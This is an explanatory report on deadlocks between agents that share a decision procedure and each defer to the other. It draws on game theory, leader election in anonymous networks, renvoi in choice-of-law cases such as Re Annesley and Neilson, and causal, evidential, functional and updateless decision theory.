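# Mutual deference deadlock between agents running the same decision procedure

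## What a mutual deference deadlock is

A mutual deference deadlock occurs when two agents each leave a decision to the other and neither acts. In philosophy and game theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a committee or a computer program. The deadlock can happen even when the agents bear each other no ill will and want exactly the same thing, because an agent's good reasons for deferring to a like-minded colleague are often reasons the colleague has too.

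Suppose two engineers manage a reservoir with a sluice at each end. The water is rising, and the telephone line between their control rooms is down. Both want only to minimize flooding. One thinks opening the north sluice would be slightly better, and the other thinks opening the south would be. Opening either one alone would prevent flooding. If both open, the water floods the whole valley, and if neither opens, the reservoir spills into a few low-lying streets. Each engineer knows the other is competent and follows the rule "let the other decide", so both wait and the streets flood.

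To *lead* is to take control of the decision, and to *defer* is to leave it to the other agent. A *deference rule* states when an agent should defer; the engineers' rule has no conditions. In a *clash*, both agents lead and get in each other's way, as would have happened if both engineers had opened their sluices. An agent's *decision procedure* is the complete method it uses to turn what it knows into an action, which may include a deference rule. A *copy* of an agent is another agent with the same decision procedure and the same goals, although the two may have different information.

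### Why an impartial agent would give up control

Most people would rather see their own plan carried out than somebody else's, even when the plans are about equally good, but an impartial agent has no such preference. Bernard Williams described this impartial attitude in his half of *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), a debate with J. J. C. Smart. Many moral outlooks hold that it makes no moral difference who receives a benefit. Consequentialism, which ranks acts by the states of affairs they lead to, extends that impartiality to who produces the benefit. It therefore attaches no moral importance to "my bringing about a certain outcome rather than someone else's producing it". Williams opposed this view because he thought it made nonsense of integrity and of the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what he himself does. The deadlock can be studied without settling that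 dispute, because some agents do reason in the way Williams disliked.

An agent that doesn't care who acts is willing to step back, but it still needs a reason to do so, usually the fear of a clash or the thought that the other agent may know more. Even a weak reason is enough, because the agent places no value on being in charge. Such reasons are hard to resist when the other agent is a copy. A more careful rule than the engineers' would be to defer to any agent that shares your goals and is at least as able as you are. A copy automatically meets both conditions, and so does the original when the copy applies the rule.

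The same impartiality does not excuse the inaction that follows. Williams calls this side of the doctrine negative responsibility, meaning that an agent is as responsible for what it allows or fails to prevent as for what it does. An engineer who accepts this cannot treat deferring as a way to avoid responsibility. She has to consider what will happen if she defers, which depends on whether her colleague is also deferring.

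Smart describes this circle in his half of *Utilitarianism For and Against*, using an example from R. B. Brandt. In wartime England the government asks everyone to heat their homes to no more than 50°F. A few warmer houses would do no harm and would make their occupants much more comfortable, but if everyone reasoned that way the result would be disastrous. A lone utilitarian among ordinary law-abiding people can work out what to do, because he can predict that nearly all of them will comply. In a society entirely of utilitarians like himself, he cannot plan without premises about what the others will do, and they need premises about what he will do.

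*When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (Corts 2006) uses a simple game-theoretic model to show that altruistic preferences can create coordination problems that selfish agents do not have. For example, if two considerate guests each leave the last biscuit for the other, it goes stale, whereas a greedy guest would have eaten it.

### The control game

The engineers' situation reduces to what we will call the control game. Each of the two agents either leads or defers, without seeing what the other does. If exactly one leads, both get 1. If both lead, both get *c*, and if both defer, both get *d*, where *c* and *d* are each less than 1.

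| | Other agent leads | Other agent defers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **This agent leads** | *c* (clash) | 1 |
| **This agent defers** | 1 | *d* (deadlock) |

For the reservoir, *c* = −1 and *d* = 0 are reasonable values, with the spill into the low streets as the zero point:

| | Other engineer leads | Other engineer defers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **This engineer leads** | −1 | 1 |
| **This engineer defers** | 1 | 0 |

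One number per cell is enough because the agents share a goal. Game theorists call this a common-payoff game, which *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) defines as one where, for any given combination of actions, all players get the same payoff. The game is also symmetric, meaning that swapping the two players doesn't change the payoffs.

The two cells that hold a 1 are a simplification. The engineers disagree about which sluice is better, so each would value her own plan slightly more. The control game leaves out this difference on the assumption that it is small compared with the loss from a clash or a deadlock. If one engineer believed that her colleague's plan would flood the town, the table would no longer describe her problem.

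The values of *c* and *d* vary widely between cases. When two neighbours see a house on fire, a second call to the fire brigade does almost no harm, so *c* is just below 1, while *d* is terrible. When two surgeons reach for the same artery, *c* may be much worse than *d*, so a rule that suits the surgeons could be a bad one for the neighbours.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In the control game, "A leads, B defers" and "B leads, A defers" are both Nash equilibria. In a *mixed strategy*, a player chooses its action at random with fixed probabilities, for example by leading if a coin lands heads and deferring if it lands tails. Smart's example was a utilitarian householder who might turn up the heating if, and only if, he threw a certain number of sixes in a row.

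Neither the deadlock nor the clash is a Nash equilibrium. If both agents defer, either could raise the payoff from *d* to 1 by leading while the other still deferred. If both lead, either could raise it from *c* to 1 by deferring while the other still led. But the test for equilibrium changes one agent's move while holding the other's fixed, and a copy with the same information cannot change its move alone. An analyst who looked only for equilibria would therefore wrongly rule out both outcomes.

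Waiting a while to see what happens does not by itself solve the engineers' problem. The table can include waiting because, as *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* points out, a single table can represent a game with several steps if each "action" is a complete contingency plan. One such plan is "Wait ten minutes, then open my sluice if nothing has happened." If both engineers adopt it, they are deadlocked for ten minutes and then clash.

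Games similar to the control game appear in the technical literature. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) uses the XOR game, in which two players choose between two actions and each gets 1 if the actions differ and 0 otherwise. This is the control game with *c* and *d* both set to 0. *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information* (2023) has an example with losses instead of rewards, in which two agents lose 1 if they take the same action and nothing if they take different ones. If both follow the same deterministic strategy, they always lose 1, but randomising can help.

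The control game also resembles chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) identifies the equilibria of chicken as the outcomes in which the drivers make opposite decisions, and the same is true of the control game. But in chicken, each driver wants the other to swerve. The engineers have no such conflict, yet they can still fail to coordinate.

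### Matching problems and role-splitting problems

Two friends agree to meet at a railway station but forget to say which exit. Any exit will do as long as they both choose it. This is a *matching problem*, which agents solve by doing the same thing. Thinking alike helps, because if the friends were copies with the same information, whatever led one to the east exit would lead the other there too.

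When two polite people reach a doorway at the same moment, one has to go first and the other has to wait. This is a *role-splitting problem*, which agents can solve only by doing different things. Thinking alike hurts here, because both people step back and then both step forward. The control game is a role-splitting problem because *c* and *d* are both below 1. If *c* were as high as 1, the agents could simply both lead.

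The two sorts of problem are nearly the same. If you swap the names of the exits for only one of the friends in the station table, you get a table in which the friends succeed by choosing different names. Classical game theory treats the two tables as one game, because renaming a player's options doesn't change them. For copies the renaming matters a great deal, because a shared procedure with shared information produces the same named action in both. Whether two people have to act differently can depend on how their actions are described. When they meet head-on in a corridor, one has to pass on the north side and the other on the south. But if both follow the rule "step to your own left", they do the same thing and get past each other.

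The difference also affects what advice is useful. In *Doing Our “Best”?*, Hayward discusses what he calls Buridanic coordination, after the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay. Two people must both do P or both do Q, and either option is fine. A third person can help by picking one at random and recommending it to both, since each then has grounds to expect the other to choose it. Recommending the same action to both engineers doesn't work, because they clash if both lead and deadlock if both defer. The adviser would have to tell one engineer to lead and the other to defer.

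In a matching problem, too, agents who think alike can get a bad result. Hayward's main example is Henry, a young altruist who would like to work for political reform. An organisation that advises people like him tells him that reform needs many people, that too few are likely to join, and that he would do more good by earning money and giving it away. Henry and his equally thoughtful friends all accept this, and reform fails because the people it needed were persuaded to stay away. They all chose the same option, but according to Hayward it was the worse of the two. A shared procedure leads the agents to the same choice, and whether that choice is good depends on the procedure.

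### Degrees of sameness

Whether thinking alike helps or hurts, the size of the effect depends on how alike the agents really are.

At one extreme, the agents have the same procedure and the same inputs, meaning everything that could affect the choice, including memories, the time on the clock and the result of any coin toss. If the procedure is deterministic, they are certain to act the same way. In a 2008 exchange on his weblog about playing a game against one's own duplicate, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wrote that every option threatens to undermine itself. Once a player settles on an option, she can be sure that her duplicate has settled on it too, and then the other option would have been better. One of his readers added that a coin would not help in a deterministic world, because both duplicates would toss heads or both would toss tails. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*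 defines symmetry breaking, in a similar setting, as the ability of agents that share one policy to arrive at different distributions over actions even though their observations are structurally identical. This report uses *symmetry breaker* more broadly, for any difference between the agents that lets one procedure give them different actions.

Copies can also run the same procedure on different inputs. This is more common in practice, because two agents in different places seldom see exactly the same thing. The engineers had different inputs, since one had evidence favouring the north sluice and the other had evidence favouring the south. Such a difference can break the symmetry only if the procedure takes it into account. Their rule, "Let the other decide", gives the same answer on every input, so the one difference that could have separated them had no effect.

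Different inputs can do harm when agents need to make the same choice. *Buridan's ass in coordination games* considers two players who have to choose the same one of two options, each acting on what it observes. If a player's probability of choosing option Y moves smoothly from near 0 to near 1 as the observation changes, it must equal one half at some point. At that point, two players who randomise independently agree only half the time, even if their procedures are identical. A shared source of randomness solves this, in effect by making their inputs more alike.

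In the loosest case, the agents' procedures are only similar, like those of two people with the same upbringing or two doctors who trained at the same hospital. Their actions need not coincide, and only observation can show how often they do. Smart treated human coordination this way, using an example from the economist Thomas Schelling in which two parachutists land separately in enemy country and need to find each other. If a bridge is the only salient feature on the map, both will head for the bridge. Smart advised utilitarians to treat this tendency as an empirical fact about human beings and plan accordingly.

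Even partial similarity helps when agents need to match and hurts when they need to differ. Suppose, to use invented figures, that whichever action one agent takes, the other takes the same action nine times in ten. In a matching problem that pays 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise, they average 0.9. In the control game with *c* = −1 and *d* = 0, they average only 0.1 when the first agent defers, since the other takes charge one time in ten. When the first agent leads, they average 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8.

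## Testing a deference rule against a copy of itself

The rule "defer to whoever knows more" can work well for years for a person whose colleagues follow other rules, and then fail the first time she works with someone who also follows it. A designer can check for this failure in advance by giving both agents the rule and working out what they would do together.

### Running the test

1. Write the rule as a function that gives one action for everything the agent might observe. Observations include the agent's own name, the time, any messages it has received and its prediction of what the other agent will do.
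2. Give both agents this function.
3. List the joint outcomes. The control game has four, one for each cell of its table.
4. Keep the outcomes in which each agent is doing what the rule prescribes, given what the other is doing. These are the *consistent* outcomes.
5. Count them. If there is one, the rule gives a definite result, which may still be a bad one. If there are none, agents who keep revising their choices will never settle. If there are several, the rule leaves the result open.

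In the control game, neither agent sees the other's move, so an agent whose rule depends on that move has to predict it. An outcome is consistent if both predictions are correct.

If the agents might have identical inputs, the designer should also cross out every outcome in which they act differently, for a reason proved below, and count the remaining outcomes. Even a rule that did well on the first count can have no outcomes left.

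### Six rules

Only four deterministic rules use no information beyond the other agent's predicted action: always defer, always lead, do the opposite of the other agent, and do the same as the other agent. The other two rules discussed here use more information, one a comparison of ability and the other a record of earlier moves.

The reservoir engineers' rule is *always defer*. Its only consistent outcome is that both agents defer, which is the deadlock. The only consistent outcome of *always lead* is the clash. If a designer had to choose between the two rules, the choice would depend on whether *c* or *d* is larger. For example, two neighbours who see a house on fire should both telephone for help, because two calls are better than none.

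The rule *defer if the other leads, and otherwise lead* has two consistent outcomes. In each, exactly one agent leads and the agents get the full payoff of 1, but the rule gives no way to choose between them. When the engineers have identical inputs, they make the same choice, so neither outcome is possible and the rule has no consistent outcome left. If they can revise their choices simultaneously, they alternate between deferring and leading. Both start by deferring, each notices that the other has deferred, and both lead. Each then notices that the other is leading, and both defer again. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that collide, correct and collide again in much the same way.

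*Do whatever the other would decide* also has two consistent outcomes, but both are wrong: either both agents lead or both defer. An engineer following the rule has to work out what her colleague would decide, while he is working out what she would decide. A computer program written this way would call itself until it ran out of memory. In a matching problem, such as the friends choosing a station exit, the rule would be harmless but useless, because it is consistent with their meeting at any exit and does not help them pick one.

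The rule *defer to the better judge* works if both agents know which of them is better. If they are equally good, "lead only if you are strictly better" makes both defer, and "defer only if the other is strictly better" makes both lead. Copies have equally good procedures, though one may have better information, such as a more reliable water gauge. The rule can also fail without a tie when agents estimate each other's ability privately, because two engineers may each believe the other is better, or each believe themselves better.

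The result of the rule *defer unless the other has already deferred* depends on timing. If one engineer moves first, she sees that nobody has deferred yet, so she defers, and her colleague sees this and leads. If they move at the same time, both defer for the same reason. If they then reconsider, each sees that the other has deferred, so both lead and they clash. A designer could easily overlook the wording that determines what happens next. If "already deferred" means at any time in the past, both keep leading. If it means in the last round, both keep switching between deferring and leading forever.

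| Rule | Consistent outcomes | Copies with identical inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always defer | Both defer | Deadlock |
| Always lead | Both lead | Clash |
| Defer if the other leads, otherwise lead | Either agent leads and the other defers | No consistent outcome; endless alternation if they keep revising |
| Do whatever the other would decide | Both lead, or both defer | No determinate answer |
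| Defer to the better judge | The better judge leads, if both agree who that is | Deadlock or clash, depending on how the rule treats ties |
| Defer unless the other has already deferred | The second to move leads, if they move in turn | Deadlock, then clash or alternation if they reconsider |

### Why identical copies cannot split roles

All six rules fail when the agents' inputs are identical, and a cleverer rule would too. Let *f* be the agents' shared decision procedure, and *x* and *y* the inputs of agents A and B.

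1. A's action is *f*(*x*) and B's action is *f*(*y*), because both run *f*.
2. If *f* is deterministic, it returns exactly one action for each input.
3. If the inputs are identical, then *x* = *y*.
4. It follows that *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*), so the agents take the same action.
5. A role-splitting problem is solved only when the agents take different actions.
6. Therefore no deterministic procedure solves a role-splitting problem for agents with identical inputs.

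In the control game, such agents can get *c* or *d* but never 1. The proof holds regardless of what happens inside *f*, which may be a single line or a long chain of reasoning about game theory that includes this proof. If an agent understands why it is about to clash with its copy and changes its mind for that reason, its copy does the same.

The proof needs all of its premises, including the strong one that the agents have identical inputs. The reservoir engineers don't satisfy that premise because each knows which sluice she controls, so the rule "lead if yours is the north sluice" would have saved the low-lying streets. Agents that don't differ at all can avoid the deadlock only by giving up determinism, and their random choices must be independent.

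### Why talking does not help

The engineers' telephone line was down, but even cooperative agents that can talk to each other cannot always break this kind of deadlock. Computer scientists study the problem as *leader election*, in which a network of processors must reach a state where exactly one of them is the leader. *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks* recounts that Dana Angluin defined the problem for anonymous networks in 1980 and gave conditions under which no solution exists.

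Her result concerns processors that have no names, run the same program, and receive information about the network only through their own links. An impossibility result of this kind also requires that the program be deterministic and that the processors start in the same state. The processors can still exchange any number of messages of any length.

The case of two agents that talk in rounds shows most clearly why messages don't help. In each round, each agent sends a message that depends on its current state, then moves to a new state that depends on its old state and the message it received from the other agent.

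- *Start.* Before the first round, both agents are in the same state.
- *Step.* Suppose they are in the same state after some number of rounds. In the next round they send the same message, because the message depends only on their state. So each receives what the other receives. Their old states and incoming messages match, so their new states match too.
- *Conclusion.* By induction, they are in the same state after every round. If one of them ever concludes "I am the leader", the other reaches the same conclusion in the same round.

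If there were no difference between the engineers, they would stay deadlocked even with a working telephone. Both would say "You do it", and then both would defer again. Conversation can give one agent information that the other has, but here neither has anything the other lacks. With the engineers' real inputs, a telephone would help a good deal, because one would say "north" and the other would say "south".

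The lecture chapter *Leader Election* gives the same proof for a ring of any number of processors that send, receive and compute in step. All of them are in the same state after every round. The result holds even if each processor knows how many there are.

Angluin's theorem applies to more than rings of identical processors because it uses an idea from topology called a *covering*. A large network covers a smaller one if every processor in the large network corresponds to one in the small network and has matching neighbours. Processors that correspond to the same one in the small network can't detect any difference between their surroundings, so they can stay in the same state throughout.

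Six people sit at a round table in the order planner, builder, checker, planner, builder, checker, and each can talk only to their immediate neighbours. This table covers a table of three. People with different jobs are easy to tell apart, but each person has a twin sitting opposite whose job and neighbours' jobs are the same. The induction applies to each pair of twins, so any deterministic rule that makes one planner a leader also makes the other a leader. A designer who has given agents different labels therefore still has to check whether any two agents share both a label and the same surroundings.

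In the slides *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks*, Fokkink drops the assumption that all processors move in step. He allows messages to take any length of time and shows that no algorithm for electing a leader is certain to finish. In a symmetric configuration, all processors are in the same state and all channels carry the same messages. If one processor takes a step, the others can take the same step and restore the symmetry, and this can go on indefinitely. Some runs may still elect a leader because one message happens to arrive early, but a designer can't rely on that timing.

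The outcome depends on the shape of the network as well as the program. Aspnes compares a ring with a line. If the processors on a line can distinguish left from right, each can identify itself by its distance from the left end. Otherwise, each processor is indistinguishable from its mirror image. A line of two then has no leader, but a line of three has an obvious candidate in the middle processor, the only one with two neighbours. The lecture chapter *Leader Election* gives the star as another asymmetric network, because its centre has more links than any other processor.

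Such a difference is useful only if the agents can discover it. Dereniowski and Pelc (2012), in *Leader Election for Anonymous Asynchronous Agents in Arbitrary Networks*, study identical agents that move around a network of unlabelled nodes. The agents can elect a leader only by exploiting asymmetries in their starting positions. But they don't know the map or their place on it, so they have to explore and share what they learn when they meet. An adversary controls how fast each agent moves.

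### Renvoi

Law has a working example of the rule "do whatever the other would decide". When a case is connected to more than one country, the court uses its *choice-of-law rules* to decide which country's law applies. That country's own choice-of-law rules may then point back to the court's own country. Lawyers call this reference back *renvoi*, and *The Rise of Renvoi in Australia* (Gray, 2007) sets out three ways a court can respond.

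The court can *reject the renvoi* by ignoring the foreign country's choice-of-law rules and applying the law that country uses for purely domestic cases. It can accept the reference back and apply its own domestic law, which is called *single renvoi*. Or it can decide the case as the foreign court would, including whatever that court would do about renvoi, which is called *double renvoi* or the *foreign court doctrine*.

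The foreign court doctrine is appealing because the result should not depend on where somebody sues. But suppose an English court asks what a French court would do, and French courts follow the doctrine too. The French court would do what an English court would do, so each court's decision depends on the other's.

The self-application test shows what each approach leads to when two countries both use it. In a dispute over a woman's estate, for example, English rules might select French law because she lived in France, while French rules select English law because she was British.

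| Approach used by both courts | An English court applies | A French court applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reject the renvoi | French domestic law | English domestic law |
| Single renvoi | English domestic law | French domestic law |
| Double renvoi | No determinate answer | No determinate answer |

When both courts reject the renvoi, each applies the other country's law, and when both use single renvoi, each applies its own. Either way a judge can decide the case, but the heirs' shares depend on which court they go to. Double renvoi is the only one of the three rules that aims at the same result in both courts, but when both use it, neither can reach one.

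Both courts could apply French law, or both could apply English law, and either outcome would satisfy the doctrine, so the circle is not a contradiction. The problem is that the doctrine requires the courts to apply the same law but gives them no basis for choosing which.

The estate in the table is modelled on the Chancery Division case *Annesley v Annesley* (1926), usually cited as *Re Annesley*. Sybil Annesley, a British subject, had lived in France since 1866 and died there in 1924. Her will disposed of all her property, but French domestic law let her give away only a third of her movable property because two of her children survived her. Mr Justice Russell held that she was domiciled in France by the English test of residence and intention, so French law applied. But she had never obtained a formal French domicile, so French rules selected the law of her nationality, and English law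 referred the question back to France.

Russell therefore had to decide as a matter of fact whether a French court would accept the reference back. Two expert witnesses told him that it would not, but he sided with a third, who was equally firm that it would. France's highest court had faced the question over a Bavarian's estate in 1882 and an American's in 1910, and had applied French domestic law both times. So Russell applied French domestic law, and Mrs Annesley's will controlled only a third of her movable property.

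The English court avoided the circle because the French court did not follow the same doctrine. Russell found that French judges used single renvoi, so their answer did not depend on what an English judge would do. If they had also followed the foreign court doctrine, his inquiry would never have ended. He seems to have been uneasy about this, because he added that he would have preferred a more direct route, in which "the law of France" would mean the law that France applies to its own nationals. This would avoid what he called "endless oscillation".

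Nearly eighty years later the problem reached Australia's highest court, the High Court, in *Neilson v Overseas Projects Corporation of Victoria Ltd* (2005). The court listed "infinite regression of reference" among the subjects of the case. Barbara Neilson had fallen down a staircase with no balustrade in a flat in Wuhan, China, provided by her husband's Australian employer. She sued the company in Western Australia. Australian rules selected the law of the place of injury, and Chinese law set a one-year limitation period for bodily injury claims, which would have defeated hers. The usual Australian period was six years. But article 146 of China's General Principles of Civil Law stated that if both parties came from the same country, the law of that country "may also be applied".

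According to Davies (2006), in *Renvoi and Presumptions about Foreign Law*, six of the seven judges held that an Australian court had to look at the whole of Chinese law, including article 146, and five of those six reasoned in line with double renvoi. The court applied Australian law by five votes to two, and Mrs Neilson won.

Justice McHugh, dissenting, thought it "logically impossible" to apply the whole of another country's law if that law might itself require the court to apply the whole of Australian law. A court could escape the regress only by leaving out part of the foreign law, and he preferred to leave out all its choice-of-law rules from the beginning.

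Scholars differ on how the majority avoided the circle. On Gray's reading, Justices Gummow and Hayne stopped it by treating any reference back to Australia as a reference to Australia's domestic law. If every court did this, the doctrine would turn into single renvoi and each court would apply its own law. Davies reads the same judges, along with two others, as finding that a Chinese court choosing Australian law would ignore Australia's choice-of-law rules. This repeats the *Re Annesley* solution, which works only when the other court follows a different rule. Davies adds that several of the judges accepted double renvoi so long as it was harmless, but expressly declined to say what should happen if both countries used it.

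Davies's criticism is persuasive. A court can follow the doctrine only if the foreign court does not, so it must first find out whether the foreign court does. He would use single renvoi in every case, so that a judge could reach an answer without knowing the foreign renvoi rule. But if the foreign court also uses single renvoi, the result depends on where the claimant sues, as the table shows.

The expert witness had also told the court almost nothing about how Chinese judges interpreted article 146, so four of the seven judges presumed that a Chinese court would interpret it as an Australian court would. Justice Kirby, dissenting, called this an "unrealistic fiction". Mortensen (2006), in *Troublesome and Obscure*, thinks no one can tell whether the High Court reached the result a Chinese court would have reached.

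Presuming that the other court reasons as you do can also create a circle where there might have been none. Davies imagines two Australians visiting the United States, one in New Jersey and one in Montana, each injured because the same Australian-made product lacked a proper warning. Both sue the manufacturer in Australia. Suppose the courts of both states would choose Australian law. New Jersey rejects renvoi, so an Australian court following *Neilson* could apply Australian domestic law and finish the case. Montana had no settled renvoi rule. If the Australian court presumed that Montana's law was the same as Australia's, it would attribute double renvoi to Montana and could never finish the case.

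## Choosing a policy for all copies at once

A designer outside the game can use the self-application test to work out what two agents will do if they share a rule. The agents may be able to work it out too. An engineer who knows that her colleague is an exact copy with the same information knows that he will do whatever she does. Decision theorists disagree about whether she should use that knowledge when she chooses, and their answers lead to different behaviour in the control game.

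### Choosing one act

Suppose the clash is worth −1 and the deadlock 0, and the agents are exact copies with identical inputs. For now, each agent can only lead or defer, and cannot randomize between the two.

In *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent compares what its possible acts would cause. Nothing it does can affect the copy in the other control room, so it treats the copy's choice as fixed but unknown. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the copy leads.

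- Leading is worth −1 with probability *q* and 1 otherwise, which comes to 1 − 2*q*.
- Deferring is worth 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, which comes to *q*.

Leading is better when 1 − 2*q* is greater than *q*, so the agent should lead only if *q* is below 1/3. For other payoffs the threshold is (1 − *d*) / (2 − *c* − *d*). It rises as deadlocks get worse and falls as clashes get worse.

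An agent that is certain its copy will defer has *q* = 0, so it leads. The copy reasons the same way and also leads, so the certainty was misplaced. If the agent is instead certain that its copy will lead, both defer, and it was wrong again. The only belief that doesn't undermine itself is *q* = 1/3, where both acts are worth 1/3 and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. Copies that break this tie by a fixed rule will match each other and get −1 or 0. (Leading with probability 1/3 is also the best shared policy for copies that can randomise.)

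In *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent chooses the act that it would be the best news to learn it had chosen. Leading proves that its copy leads too, so leading is worth −1. Deferring likewise proves that its copy defers, so deferring is worth 0, and both agents defer. The agent ignores the two outcomes worth 1, in which only one agent leads, because it regards them as impossible. If a clash were better than a deadlock, both would lead.

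The evidential agent still compares only *c* with *d* when the agents match less reliably, such as nine times in ten. If the other agent matches with probability *r*, the chance of a good split is 1 − *r* whichever act the first agent chooses, so it cancels out of the comparison. This result holds as long as *r* is above zero.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularised a similar idea in the early 1980s under the name *superrationality*. A superrational player assumes that equally rational players facing the same problem will reach the same answer. It therefore considers only outcomes in which everyone acts alike, and chooses the action that leads to the best of them. This works well in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the control game, a superrational player with no means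 of randomising settles for the deadlock.

### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a theory meant to keep what is right in this reasoning without treating every correlation as a reason to act. In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Their opening example is a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. If both co-operate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. An FDT agent co-operates because it treats its choice as settling the conclusion of the reasoning they both follow.

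The formal definition is:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* in *A* that maximises E[*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)]

Here *x* is what the agent has observed, *P* is its probability distribution over possible states of the world, and *A* is the set of available acts. *V* is the value of the outcome, and E[...] is its expected value. *G* is a graph showing which things depend on which others, including things that depend on the result of a calculation. The *do* operator, from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable to a chosen value and updates only the variables that depend on it. FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) appears on both sides because the agent's model of the world includes a variable for the output of the agent's own procedure.

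The corresponding formula for CDT has do(Act = *a*), where Act is the agent's physical act. The copy's act isn't downstream of Act, so the intervention doesn't change it. In FDT, the intervention is on a variable upstream of both agents' acts. When an FDT agent in the control game sets its output to "lead", both agents lead in its model, for a payoff of −1. When it sets the output to "defer", both defer, for a payoff of 0, so the agent defers.

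FDT and EDT agree here because the correlation between exact copies comes from a shared procedure. They can disagree when a correlation has some other source. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo that both happen to be pink. If the Paris calculator had been green, the Tokyo one would still be pink. But if both work properly and are given the same sum, an FDT agent that imagines one giving a different answer will imagine the other giving that answer too.

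The printed formula takes the observation *x* as given and maximises over *acts* to find the best single response. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a *policy*, a full mapping from observations to acts. They say this makes a difference in certain multi-agent dilemmas, though not in any that the paper discusses. The control game is one of those dilemmas, provided the agents have different inputs, so a programmer who implemented the formula as printed would miss the improvement.

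### Wei Dai's numbered copies

Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT) in 2009. An agent following UDT judges its options from the standpoint it held before making its observations. The following year, Dai found a problem that showed why the choice between acts and policies matters. In the problem, someone tells you that you have just been copied and that each copy has a different number, 1 or 2. Yours is 1. You must choose option A or B without communicating with the other copy. You each get $10 if your choices differ and nothing if they match.

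In the original theory, now known as UDT 1, an agent receives an input and, for each possible output, works out what would follow logically if its procedure returned that output for that input. It then returns the output with the best consequences. To use this method, copy 1 has to know what choosing A would imply about copy 2, and there are two natural assumptions it could make.

If copy 1 choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry the same holds for B. Both options are then worth $0 to copy 1, and it can't do better.

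Suppose copy 1 assumes that *copy 2 chooses the other option*. If copy 1 choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry copy 1 choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A. Both options are now worth $10, so copy 1 is indifferent and might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way with its own number and also chooses A, so the assumption was false and they get nothing.

A person could easily think of a solution, such as giving A to copy 1 and B to copy 2. Dai asked whether an agent could find one just by following the logical links between one copy's act and the other's, and it can't on either assumption.

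His fix, UDT 1.1, has the agent optimise a mapping from numbers to options. After receiving its number, the agent lists every possible mapping, works out what would happen if both copies used each one, and selects the best. Only then does it use its own number, to look up its option in that mapping. With two inputs and two options, there are four mappings. The table also gives their values in the control game, where the inputs are the engineers' sluices and the options are leading and deferring.

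| Copy 1 (north) | Copy 2 (south) | Each copy gets in Dai's problem | Payoff in the control game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (lead) | A (lead) | $0 | −1 |
| B (defer) | B (defer) | $0 | 0 |
| A (lead) | B (defer) | $10 | 1 |
| B (defer) | A (lead) | $10 | 1 |

Two mappings tie for best. If the agent takes whichever comes first in its list, copy 1 selects the third row and chooses A. Copy 2 runs the same search, selects the same row and chooses B. The engineers would use the same search to arrive at the rule that north leads and south defers.

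The result is the one you would have arranged if you had known about the copying beforehand. You could have left both copies a note that read "Number 1 takes A, number 2 takes B." *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) includes the ability to make such a commitment among its principles for agents that may have duplicates. The commitment fails if the later self has forgotten it or has different preferences. Under UDT 1.1 the copies don't need the note, because each can work out what you would have written.

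### What policy choice needs

The repair works only if the copies have different inputs, since no deterministic procedure can assign different roles to agents with identical inputs. Both copies must also know that their inputs differ. An engineer who knows which sluice she is at but thinks her colleague might be at the same one can't rely on the third row.

The copies also need a shared way of choosing between the tied mappings. Suppose copy 1 searches the table from the top and copy 2 from the bottom. Copy 1 chooses the third row, which assigns it A, and copy 2 chooses the fourth row, which also assigns it A. Both end up with A and get nothing, even though each has found an optimal policy.

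Exact copies share a tie-breaking rule because it is part of their procedure, but they can still deadlock, depending on how the rule is worded. "Take the mapping in which copy 1 leads" picks out the same row for both copies, but "Take the mapping in which the other agent leads" picks out the fourth row for copy 1 and the third for copy 2, so both defer. A programmer could give both agents the second rule to make them polite, and so recreate the original deadlock within a theory designed to avoid it.

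Dai called the fix straightforward only for agents that already have the same source code and the same preferences. Sharing source code doesn't guarantee shared preferences. Armstrong gives the example of two nationalists from different countries who both believe "my country right or wrong". They state the same belief, but want different things because "my" refers to a different country for each. Similarly, if the engineer who leads also gets a small bonus and each engineer cares about her own bonus, each ranks a different row first. They then have a bargaining problem, which UDT 1.1 does not address.

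Choosing a whole policy isn't enough on its own either. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) represents an agent's decision rule and the decision it produces as separate variables, to show what depends on each. In a model containing only physical causes, an agent's policy doesn't affect its twin's, so an agent that picks the best policy for itself still has no reason to co-operate with its twin in a prisoner's dilemma. To have one, it must also assume that both policies follow from the same logical fact. In the control game, an engineer who didn't assume this would have to guess her colleague's policy, just as the causal agent had to guess his act.

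Finally, the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of possible inputs. With two acts, ten possible inputs give 1,024 policies and thirty give more than a billion. An agent that can receive long sequences of observations could never check them all, so it would need a shortcut, and its copy would have to use the same one.

### Whether UDT 1 was already enough

The original theory, UDT 1, can solve Dai's problem if the agents have suitable beliefs about logical consequences, and it leaves open how they arrive at those beliefs. Suppose copy 1 believes that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 believes that copy 1 will choose A whatever copy 2 does. Copy 1 then expects $10 from A and nothing from B, so it chooses A. Copy 2 expects the reverse, so it chooses B, and both beliefs turn out to be true.

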